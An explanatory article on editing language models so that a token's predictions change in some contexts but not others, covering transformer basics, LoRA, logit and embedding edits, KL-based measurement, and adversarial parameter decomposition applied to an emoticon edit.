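# Changing what a language model does with a token in some contexts and not in others

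## Why replacing a token changes every context it appears in

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. After each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Model editing changes some of these probabilities after training, either by altering a few of the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or by intervening in the calculation while the model runs.

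Many tokens have several uses, which makes it hard to edit a model's behaviour in just one of them. A colon opens an emoticon in "see you there :)", introduces a list in "Ingredients:" and separates hours from minutes in "10:30". An edit meant only for emoticons should change the model's predictions in those target contexts and leave them unchanged in the much larger set of other contexts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* when they set out to make a small model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". They write that the change "can't be achieved with a token-level remapping", meaning a change that depends only on which token it is, such as swapping one token for another wherever it occurs. The reason depends on where in the model the colon of an emoticon starts to differ from the colon of a list.

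### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture as a token embedding, then a series of layers, then an unembedding. The embedding is a table with one row of numbers, a vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The emoticon model has 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in each row. The row for ":" is the same in every text the model processes.

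The layers come next (the emoticon model has four, large models have many more). At each position in the text the model keeps a running total called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that total. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it takes something from the vectors at earlier tokens and adds it to the vector at the present one. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, then works on each position separately. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, put the steps into three short equations, where $x_i$ is the residual stream on entering layer $i$:

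$$x_0 = \text{Embed}(\text{tokens}), \qquad x'_i = x_i + \text{Attn}_i(x_i), \qquad x_{i+1} = x'_i + \text{MLP}_i(x'_i)$$

A hidden activation is the vector at one position and layer. It contains no information about the surrounding words until the first attention step, after which it combines the token's identity with information from the preceding text.

At the end the unembedding, also a table with one row per token, turns the final activation $h$ into a score for each possible next token. The score for token $w$, its logit, is the dot product $u_w \cdot h$ of that token's row with the activation. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

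$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{e^{u_w \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{u_j \cdot h}}$$

Some models, including the emoticon model, use the same table to read tokens and to predict them. In such a "tied" model, changing the row for ":" changes both how the model reads a colon and how likely it is to predict one.

Elhage and colleagues also consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers. Its logits come from multiplying the two tables together, so its prediction depends only on the present token, and at best it can learn how often each token follows another. It makes the same prediction after every colon, and no edit could change that prediction after some colons and not others, because the model cannot distinguish them.

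A full-sized model processes the colon's vector extensively. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers in most open model families partly cancel each other's contributions. They counted these corrections at each token in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, defining a correction as two neighbouring layers' contributions having a cosine similarity below −0.1, which means they point partly in opposite directions. Words such as "sustainability" average fewer than 8 corrections, while the group that includes the colon, numbers, dates and brackets averages more than 11. They describe the colon as a mark whose role varies with usage, and interpret the extra corrections as settling the token's role. Corrections also increase by about one for every 1,000 tokens of added context, which gives some support to this interpretation, though experiments on ambiguous words give more direct evidence that activations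 separate meanings.

### Read directions and write directions

An MLP consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In the emoticon model, the input matrix turns the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072, one for each "neuron", and the output matrix turns the neurons' activations back into 768 numbers. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$, the MLP adds $\sum_i a_i v_i$ to the residual stream. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets each neuron's input weights as a key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its output vector as a value, which pushes the prediction towards certain tokens. Much later work relies on this interpretation.

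Neurons are only one way of cutting up the output matrix. A more general piece is the rank-one matrix, which is the product $u v^\top$ of a column vector and a row vector. Its effect on an input $x$ is

$$(u v^\top)\, x = (v \cdot x)\, u$$

The bracket on the right is a single number that measures how far the input points along $v$. The piece then adds $u$, scaled by that number, to the output. So $v$ is the read direction and $u$ is the write direction. With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (0, 3)$, the input $(2, 5)$ gives $(0, 6)$, and the input $(0, 5)$ gives $(0, 0)$. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such pieces in many different ways.

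This suggests a way to edit. If a piece's read direction picks out emoticons, an editor can leave it alone and replace the write direction, and the piece will then respond in the same contexts but push towards a different token. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an edit of this type for single neurons. The editor asks for a change of $\delta$ in how strongly the neuron pushes one token $s$, with no change for any other token. That is usually impossible to meet exactly, since the vocabulary is so much larger than the residual stream, so the method takes the least-squares solution

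$$\Delta v_i = \delta\,(W_U W_U^\top)^{-1} u_s$$

where $W_U$ holds the unembedding vectors as its columns. The editor adds this change to the neuron's old output vector. Its direction depends only on the token and the unembedding, and $\delta$ sets its size and sign. How strongly the change acts at a given position still depends on how active the neuron is there, and that depends on context.

Training can also find the two directions. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix $W_0$ and train a small addition to it:

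$$h = W_0 x + B A x$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-one pieces, each pairing a read direction (a row of $A$) with a write direction (a column of $B$). (*BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, calls the two matrices "reduction" and "reconstruction".) $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unedited model, and afterwards the editor can merge the product into $W_0$ without slowing the model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. For a matrix of the emoticon model's size, 768 by 3,072, rank one means training 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Because the addition acts on $x$, a hidden activation, it can respond to context if the training data rewards this.

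### The argument

Write $t$ for the token at the present position, $c$ for the text before it, and $f(t, c)$ for the model's prediction of what comes next. Let $T$ be the set of target contexts and $q$ the prediction the editor wants there. The goal is a model $g$ with

$$g(t, c) = \begin{cases} q(t, c) & \text{if } (t, c) \in T \\ f(t, c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A remapping of the input is a function $\rho$ from tokens to tokens. The remapped model computes $f(\rho(t), c)$, with $\rho$ also applied to the tokens in $c$. Since $\rho(t)$ does not depend on $c$, the colon has exactly one image. If that image is the colon itself, no colon changes; otherwise every colon changes, including those in lists and clock times as well as emoticons. So when $T$ contains some colons but not others, no choice of $\rho$ produces $g$.

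Remapping a token does little harm if nearly every occurrence of it is a target. "Hogwarts" is a fair example for someone who wants a model to forget Harry Potter.

A hidden activation, unlike $\rho$, depends on both $t$ and $c$. An edit can add a fixed direction $w$ to it in an amount that varies:

$$h' = h + m(h)\, w$$

The number $m(h)$ is the edit's condition. For a rank-one piece, it is the dot product of the read direction with the piece's input. The edit can affect two colons differently if $m(h)$ differs between them, which requires their activations to differ. Their activations are always identical straight after the embedding but can differ after attention.

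In the emoticon case, an editor could remap tokens at the model's input or output. At the input, the editor could replace ":" with a token that the model already tends to follow with "o". But this would also remove the colon from "Note:", "10:30" and every web address. It would affect predictions further along in the text too, because attention carries the replacement's vector to later positions. At the output, the editor could print "o" whenever the model chooses ")". This would change ":)" to ":o", but it would also change "f(x)" to "f(xo". It would leave ":(" unchanged unless the editor also replaced "(", which would break opening brackets as well.

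A rule for the whole string ":)" can apply only after the model has produced the ")", because the next character does not exist yet when the model reads ":" and assigns probabilities to the next token. The rule is therefore a find-and-replace on finished text, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged and also corrupts phrases like "(three options:)". If a tokenizer stores ":)" as a single token, remapping that token would handle that spelling but miss ":-)".

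Suppose a text contains 1,000 colons, 20 of which open emoticons. A remapping changes all 1,000, while an edit with an imperfect condition might change 90% of the emoticon colons and, by mistake, a small share of the others.

| Edit (invented figures) | Emoticon colons changed, of 20 | Other colons changed, of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Remap ":" | 20 | 980 |
| Condition with 1% false responses | 18 | about 10 |
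| Condition with 5% false responses | 18 | 49 |

Even the poor condition in the table leaves unchanged 931 colons that the remapping would have changed. But because emoticons are rare, a false-response rate of just 1% means that over a third of the colons a conditional edit changes are the wrong ones. At 5%, nearly three quarters are.

### Where the argument is weaker

By this argument, token identity can't be used to select contexts. But a change to a token's row in the embedding table can still affect the prediction much more in some contexts than in others. Replacing the row $e_t$ with $e_t + d$ introduces the same $d$ at every occurrence of the token, but the computation that follows is nonlinear and depends on the neighbouring words.

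Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, use this to erase concepts from models. They split the embedding rows into shared features, find the features that belong to the unwanted concept, and subtract only those from the rows of between a few dozen and 174 tokens. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts from 84.4% to 45.8% (guessing gives 25%). Replacing the same rows with the vocabulary's average row, which is close to a plain remapping, lowered it only to 69.6%. They also combined the method with an edit to the MLP weights to erase Harry Potter from Gemma 2, a small Google model. The edited model could no longer name the main character of Harry Potter but still answered correctly about Prince Harry.

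One row therefore had different effects in two contexts, but the editors had not specified those contexts, and other cases came out worse. After the same combined procedure erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose. But when asked to define romance, it described a musical style, and when asked for a romantic film, it fell into a repeating loop. Incoherent answers clustered on tokens that rarely occur outside the erased concept, as one would hope, but the edit also disrupted film recommendations, an ordinary use of "romantic". The embedding edit may not be the only cause, since the procedure also changed the MLP weights, and methods that leave embeddings unchanged show the same clustering.

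The same problem arises on the output side, where the least selective tool is a constant bias on a token's logit. OpenAI's "logit_bias" setting, for example, takes a number from −100 to 100 for each token the user lists. Adding a bias $b$ multiplies the odds of the token against any other by $e^b$ in every context. A bias of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which raises a probability of 1% to 60% and one of 0.01% to 1.5%. The change in probability depends only on how likely the token already was. If "o" had a probability of 1% both after an emoticon's colon and in a list of letters, it rises to 60% in both places.

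A change to the token's unembedding row behaves differently. If $u_w$ becomes $u_w + d$, the logit becomes

$$(u_w + d) \cdot h = u_w \cdot h + d \cdot h$$

and the added term depends on the final hidden activation, which has already taken in the context. A constant bias is the special case where $d$ lies along a coordinate of $h$ that always equals one, as Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, point out. Choose $d$ along a direction where emoticon colons differ from other colons, and a row edit becomes partly selective. It stops being a token-level remapping in the sense of the argument, even though it changes just one entry in a table.

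How selective such an edit can be is an empirical matter. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, tried a related change that acts on the whole unembedding at once. From pairs of good and bad responses they extract a few directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, and correct the logits by

$$\Delta z = -\alpha\,(W_U V)(V^\top h)$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. Here $W_U$ has the unembedding vectors as rows. The correction depends on the prompt through $V^\top h$. Overall accuracy went up in all nine combinations of model and task that they tested. On Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with a habit of calling external tools it does not need, needless calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%. Accuracy over all tool decisions rose less, from 57.0% to 66.1%, which means the edit also suppressed some calls that the model did need. A simple classifier shows how much the chosen directions leave out. Given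 the full final activation, it ranked a task that needs a tool above one that does not 94% of the time. Given only the eight coordinates in $V^\top h$, it managed 81%.

Changing a token in every context also risks breaking the model. Suslik and colleagues left the unembedding alone because, in early experiments, even small changes to it severely degraded the model's text. Tests by He and colleagues showed no systematic loss in mathematics and science, but their edits were limited to directions extracted for the behaviour and to selected positions. Suslik and colleagues give no figures for their early experiments, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more.

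### Two measures of an edit

Every edit needs two measurements. The first is success in target contexts, measured as either how often the model does what the editor wants there or the average probability it gives to the intended token. For the emoticon edit, this is the probability of "o" after an emoticon's opening character.

The other is the off-target effect, any change the edit causes outside the target contexts. Researchers often measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With $P$ for the unedited model's prediction at some position and $Q$ for the edited model's,

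$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as $Q$ assigns lower probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Suppose the unedited model gives "o" a probability of 0.1% after "Note:". If the edit raises this to 0.2% and scales down the other tokens' probabilities to compensate, the divergence is about 0.0003 (with natural logarithms). If the edit raises it to 50%, the divergence is about 0.69.

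Averaging the divergence over a whole text can hide the damage a remapping does. If the remapping in the invented example causes a divergence of 0.69 at each of the 980 colons it wrongly changes in a text of 100,000 tokens, the average over the whole text is below 0.007, ignoring knock-on damage to later words. That looks harmless, although the remapping has spoiled every ordinary colon in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues partly guard against this by reporting two averages, one over the 20 tokens on either side of each place where the edit should act and one over the rest of the dataset.

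The choice of tokens to compare can also hide damage. Cho and colleagues edited single unembedding rows to make a token up to 20 times more or less likely on average. With the edited token left out, they found a KL divergence of less than one part in a million, which shows that the other tokens kept their relative odds. This measure suits their purpose, since they wanted to change the token's probability everywhere. For a selective edit, it would miss the main risk, that the new token appears in contexts where it shouldn't.

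Neither success nor off-target effect means much without the other. An edit of zero strength has no off-target effect, and a remapping that forces an "o" after every colon has perfect success. Most edits have a strength setting that changes both measures, so a fair way to compare edits is to measure their off-target effects at the same level of success, or to plot one measure against the other as the strength varies.

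## Splitting a model's weights into parts that act only in some contexts

A conditional edit needs a read direction that responds in the target contexts and hardly anywhere else. LoRA finds one by training on examples of the new behaviour, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to recover directions the model already uses. It splits the weight matrices into many small pieces, each of which matters only in some contexts, and an editor can search these for one that fits the target. Bushnaq and colleagues published the version used for the emoticon edit in May 2026 through Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They call it adversarial parameter decomposition and abbreviate it to VPD, because an earlier method was called APD.

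That earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), split a model into components that were each as large as the model, which took too much memory for anything but toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, used rank-one components instead and removed them at random to test which ones mattered. It handled slightly larger models, but still not a full language model. VPD keeps most of SPD, but also searches for the most damaging removals and penalizes components that matter too often.

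### Subcomponents and causal importance

VPD writes each weight matrix $W$ as

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, with read direction $v_c$ and write direction $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the subcomponents don't capture. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can be larger than the matrix's rank. For example, an MLP output matrix in the emoticon model has a rank of at most 768, and Bushnaq and colleagues gave it 3,584 subcomponents. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, produces no more pieces than the rank, and its read directions are all at right angles to one another. These limits are a problem if models store more features than they have dimensions, as many researchers believe, because the features' directions must then overlap.

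Many sums of subcomponents equal $W$, but most are useless. To choose among them, VPD gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in a text. A value of 0 means that removing some or all of the subcomponent at that position should leave the model's output unchanged, while a value of 1 means that all of it is needed to produce that output.

VPD trains a second network to predict these values while it learns the subcomponents. This transformer takes the original model's hidden activations and outputs an importance for every subcomponent at every position. Judging by its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It attends in both directions, so a subcomponent's importance at one position can depend on later positions.

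An edited model runs without this second network, so causal importance can't serve as an edit's condition. The condition is still the dot product of the read direction with the input $x$. Multiplied by the length of the write direction, this gives what Bushnaq and colleagues call the subcomponent's activation:

$$a_c = \|u_c\|\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Activation and importance often agree. One subcomponent in the third layer's MLP matters mainly on verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is a preposition, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0. Both are the same token, so the difference comes from context. If an editor gave this subcomponent a new write direction, the change would be over six times as strong at the first "like" as at the second, but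 it would still affect the second.

In other cases, a subcomponent's activation is high where its importance is low. An attention subcomponent in the second layer has a high activation on most forms of "to be" and on similar verbs such as "seems", but it is usually important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is". Attention matches a query at the current token with keys at earlier tokens, and after "she was" no earlier key strongly matches this subcomponent's query. Deleting the subcomponent would therefore have little effect on "she was". Rewriting it could still do harm there, because the new query might match an earlier key. An editor who plans to rewrite a subcomponent should therefore check its activations as well as its importance.

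### What the training rewards

During training, VPD repeatedly runs the model with some of its subcomponents turned down. It multiplies each one by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full strength. One with importance 0 can have any strength from zero to full, depending on $r_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

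$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 2{\times}10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$, is the mean of the squared entries of the remainders, and it keeps the remainders small. The subcomponents and remainders add up to the original weights by definition, so without this term the remainders could do much of the model's computation.

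The two middle terms are easiest to write with $s_c = \sum g_c^{\,p}$, where the sum runs over all $N$ positions in a batch of texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ pushes down the number of important subcomponents at each position. The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a plain count. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the sum at the start but about 0.40 at the end.

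$\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}}$ discourages subcomponents from serving two functions. The sum of two unrelated rank-one pieces sometimes also has rank one, for instance when they share a write direction, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$ does not favor keeping them separate. Before the division by $N$, a merged piece that is fully important at 500 of 1,000 positions adds $500 \log_2 501$, or about 4,480, to the frequency term. Two separate pieces, each fully important at 250 positions, add about 3,990 in total. Editing a merged piece would affect both of its functions. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such pieces in some of their decompositions, usually with one function when the dot product was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

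The first two terms measure the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}}$, VPD draws each $r_c$ at random. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, it adjusts the $r_c$ by gradient ascent to maximise the divergence. Random removal mostly tests the average case. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without the adversarial term, a search could find supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal left the model predicting worse than chance.

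### Why removal must be safe in any combination

A simpler test would be to remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues show that this test is too weak by describing a decomposition that amounts to a lookup table. Each text in the training data gets its own component, which produces the right output on that text by itself and is marked as important only there. One more component, marked as unimportant everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. This decomposition needs only one component per text and passes the simpler test, but it contains no information about how the model works.

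A model with a single weight shows what would go wrong for an editor. Suppose the model multiplies its input by 2, and there are two texts. The lookup table gives each text a component of 2 ($\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$), so the extra component $\theta_3$ must be −2.

| Components kept | Total weight | Output on text 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | Correct |
| $\theta_1$ only | 2 | Correct |
| $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ | 4 | Twice too large |
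| $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ | 0 | Zero |

An editor who wants to change the model's behaviour on text 2 would naturally delete $\theta_2$, since it is important only on that text. But deleting it leaves a total weight of 0, which also ruins the model's behaviour on text 1. The adversarial term penalises this decomposition heavily, because the adversary can remove $\theta_2$ and keep $\theta_3$ on text 1.

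When subcomponents can be safely removed in any combination, an editor can work on one group without knowing what all the others do. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of erasing a model's knowledge of biology. The editor would remove the subcomponents that are important only in biology texts, and the model's predictions on all other texts would need to stay the same. The training tests this kind of removal but not rewriting, because the masks only scale a subcomponent between zero and full strength, without changing its direction.

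A decomposition can't reasonably be expected to be completely robust, because pieces that a text doesn't use still add a little noise, some of it positive and some negative, which mostly cancels out. An optimiser that could choose $r_c$ separately for each text could keep all the positive noise and remove all the negative. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the optimiser use the same $r_c$ across a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find faults that recur.

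### The decomposed model

The four-layer model from the emoticon edit has 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the embedding table. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 ended up with more than a negligible average importance. About 205 of these, or roughly 2%, are important at a typical position.

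The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71 (lower is better). Removing only the remainder raises the loss to 2.72, and randomly removing unimportant pieces raises it to 2.84. Keeping only the subcomponents with some importance at each position gives 2.94, which the original model had already reached after about 12% of its training. The 205 subcomponents account for much of what the model does at a position but miss many of its finer predictions.

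Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with transcoders, a common tool for finding context-specific parts of a model. A transcoder is a wide network that learns to imitate an MLP while using only a few of its units, called latents, at a time. They replaced all four MLPs with each method's sparse version and measured how much the loss rose. At equal sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways they counted active parts. However, they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final predictions and the transcoders to preserve each layer's output. Once they trained the transcoders on final predictions too, VPD no longer did better. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

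Those retrained transcoders were fragile. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 3 when they received the slightly wrong outputs of earlier transcoders. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions, and also when only one MLP was replaced at a time. This consistency probably matters more for editing than the best score does, since any edit changes what later layers receive.

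The other comparison concerns feature splitting, in which a larger set of latents divides one general feature into several narrow ones. If an emoticon latent split into one for forum posts and another for chat logs, an edit to the first would miss the emoticons in chat logs. Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted with a different threshold from the one that gives 9,972). With transcoders, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

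They also checked for splitting geometrically, by measuring what share of the parts in a small decomposition had more than one close match in a decomposition eight times larger. The share was 57.0% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. The low figure for VPD is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because VPD runs that differ only in their random starting point also produce rather different subcomponents. Between such runs, a write direction's best match has an average cosine similarity of 0.48, just under the 0.5 that counts as a match in the splitting test. Transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, reach 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, someone editing the model who finds no suitable subcomponent in one run might find one in another.

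### How well the decomposition withstands attack

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the finished decomposition by giving the adversarial optimiser increasing numbers of steps. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore wrecks the model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise describes the any-combination requirement as only partly satisfied.

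An editor is unlikely to find one of these combinations by accident, since that takes a long, directed search. Random removal, which raises the loss by only 0.13, is a better guide to what a careless edit might do. But an edit changes related subcomponents together, not at random, and neither figure measures the harm from that.

The tests also show that a small set of subcomponents can easily be mistaken for the whole explanation. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a minimal set without an adversary, they found six subcomponents that alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895. One path carries the femaleness of "princess" forward, and another responds to the verb. But when the adversary could choose which of the other subcomponents to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept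 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability dropped to 0.443 under attack. An editor who changed the six would be changing real parts of the computation, but could not treat the rest of the model as irrelevant to it.

### Larger models

In a forum post announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In its *Paper Summary*, Goodfire is more cautious and expects larger models to require further changes to the technique. One reader of the forum post worried that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, when a model's most important computations might be useful almost everywhere. VPD can represent such computations to some extent. One attention subcomponent, which helps the model attend to recent tokens, is important at 96.7% of positions. But the frequency term penalises such pieces,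 and results from a four-layer model can't show whether this penalty would distort more complex behaviour.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran the first independent test of VPD on larger models. They applied it to one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B. They then showed a language model four texts in which a subcomponent was active and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right 37% of the time for GPT-2's subcomponents, 20% for Gemma's and 22% for Qwen's, so the subcomponents from the two larger models had no recognisable theme.

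Cao and colleagues also tested editing. They picked a feature in the matrix's output, removed the subcomponents that affected it most, and compared the change in that feature with the change in others. On GPT-2 and Qwen, VPD's removals were 0.9 times as selective as removing the same number of subcomponents at random, and on Gemma they were 0.5 times as selective. With their own method, removals were 3.1 times as selective as random ones on GPT-2, 6.7 times on Qwen and 2.7 times on Gemma. This method ties each subcomponent to a feature in the hidden activations and trains it to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. They have since used it to decompose all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small together.

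Developers of a competing method ran these tests of VPD, on one matrix per model. VPD needs careful tuning, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the weight on the importance term in particular usually needs adjusting for each new model. Poor settings could therefore explain some of the failure. But ignoring low importances, which had helped in the four-layer model, left the scores on the larger models near chance. Adding the local training signal to VPD also did little to improve its edits.

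Another way to handle larger models is to decompose only the parts that matter for a chosen set of texts. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) did this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, leaving everything else to a large remainder. They targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the four-layer model. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. One of them is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it too distinguishes contexts where the tokens look the same.

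They then tested a 12-layer model on two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing the subcomponents specific to one line stopped the model from completing that line and barely changed its output on other text (KL divergence below 0.01). Running the decomposition on the two lines alone, without ordinary text, produced the lookup-table problem in a real model. The decomposition still reproduced both completions, but removing any of its subcomponents did heavy damage on other text.

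Vigouroux and Sharkey also tried rewriting subcomponents, which training doesn't test. They swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, one pair in attention and one in an MLP, and left the read directions alone. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, including places where the model predicted "np" for unrelated reasons. They tried only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. But a short, fixed phrase is easy to edit, and they expect that editing a model's knowledge of the world will take more care in choosing both the texts and the edit.

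## Making a model complete every emoticon as a surprised face

Two months before the "np" and "pd" swap, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent of the four-layer model to make it finish emoticons with an "o". Their examples of emoticons are ":)", ":-(", "XD", ";)" and "=)", so the edit has to make the model predict "o" after ":", "X", ";" and "=" in emoticons without changing its predictions where those tokens have other uses.

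The edit changes only what the model predicts right after ":". The edited model should predict "o" there, so it writes ":o" where it would have written ":)" or ":-(". If a prompt already ends in ":-", the model may still finish it with a bracket, because the edit doesn't change what it predicts after "-".

### Choosing a subcomponent

Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that are active on the opening characters of emoticons and have low or zero activations elsewhere, including on the same characters in other uses. All six belong to the output matrix of the MLP in layer 2, the third of four layers (numbering starts at zero). They chose to edit 2.mlp.down:2359, which Goodfire describes as recognising the "eyes" of emoticons.

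Recognizing an emoticon at its colon is partly a guess, because the model processes the colon in "see you there :)" before the bracket appears. The read direction can respond only to signs that an emoticon is likely, such as a chatty message or a sentence that has just ended. Some colons that look like the start of an emoticon will introduce a list instead, and no edit at this position could distinguish the two.

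The other five subcomponents are unchanged and still contribute to the prediction at emoticon openings, so the new output of subcomponent 2359 has to outweigh anything they add in favour of other tokens.

### Replacing the write direction

Write $x$ for the matrix's input, and $v$ and $u$ for the read and write directions of 2359, so that its share of the output is $(v \cdot x)\,u$. Bushnaq and colleagues keep $v$ and replace $u$ with

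$$u' = -\alpha\,\hat{o}, \qquad \hat{o} = \frac{u_{\text{o}}}{\|u_{\text{o}}\|}$$

Here $u_{\text{o}}$ is the row for "o" in the unembedding, $\hat{o}$ is the same direction with length one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. Subtracting the old piece from the matrix and adding the new one gives

$$W' = W - u v^\top + u' v^\top = W - (u + \alpha\,\hat{o})\,v^\top$$

On an input $x$, the new matrix produces

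$$W'x = Wx - (v \cdot x)\,u - \alpha\,(v \cdot x)\,\hat{o}$$

The middle term cancels the subcomponent's original output, and the last term adds the new one. The edit needs no training, and $\alpha$ is the only number the editor has to choose.

In their figure captions, Bushnaq and colleagues describe the edit as "adding" the unembedding vector to the write vector, but their formula replaces the write vector. Addition would leave the subcomponent's old output in place, competing with the "o". Adding a positive multiple of $\hat{o}$ would also make "o" less likely in emoticons, because of the sign of the read activation.

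### Why the formula has a minus sign

The read activation $v \cdot x$ of 2359 is negative on emoticon openings. The new write vector has a minus sign, so the two signs cancel and the residual stream gains a positive multiple of $\hat{o}$, which raises the logit for "o".

Nothing about emoticons makes the read activation negative. A decomposition determines only the product $uv^\top$, and reversing both vectors leaves the product unchanged:

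$$(-u)(-v)^\top = u v^\top$$

VPD could equally well have produced the reversed pair. The read activation would then have been positive on emoticons, and the editor would have written $+\alpha\,\hat{o}$ to get the same result. So an editor has to check the sign of the activation in the target contexts before choosing a new write direction.

Many ordinary neurons need the same check of their activation's sign. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) traced individual predictions in a range of models back to the neurons and attention channels behind them. Many recent models use gated MLPs, which compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two values derived from the input. In these models, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations, and ignoring the sign led to the wrong tokens.

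A subcomponent has no threshold, so the edit also acts where the read activation is positive, and there it pushes "o" down. Some subcomponents seem to have one function for each sign, and if 2359 were one of them, the edit would erase its second function too. Its low activations outside emoticons suggest that it has no second function.

### A worked example

Suppose $\alpha$ is 3 and the read activation is −4 at an emoticon's colon and 0.1 at a list's colon. At the emoticon's colon, the edited subcomponent adds $-3 \times -4 = 12$ times $\hat{o}$ to the residual stream. At the list's colon, it adds $-3 \times 0.1 = -0.3$ times $\hat{o}$, a slight push away from "o".

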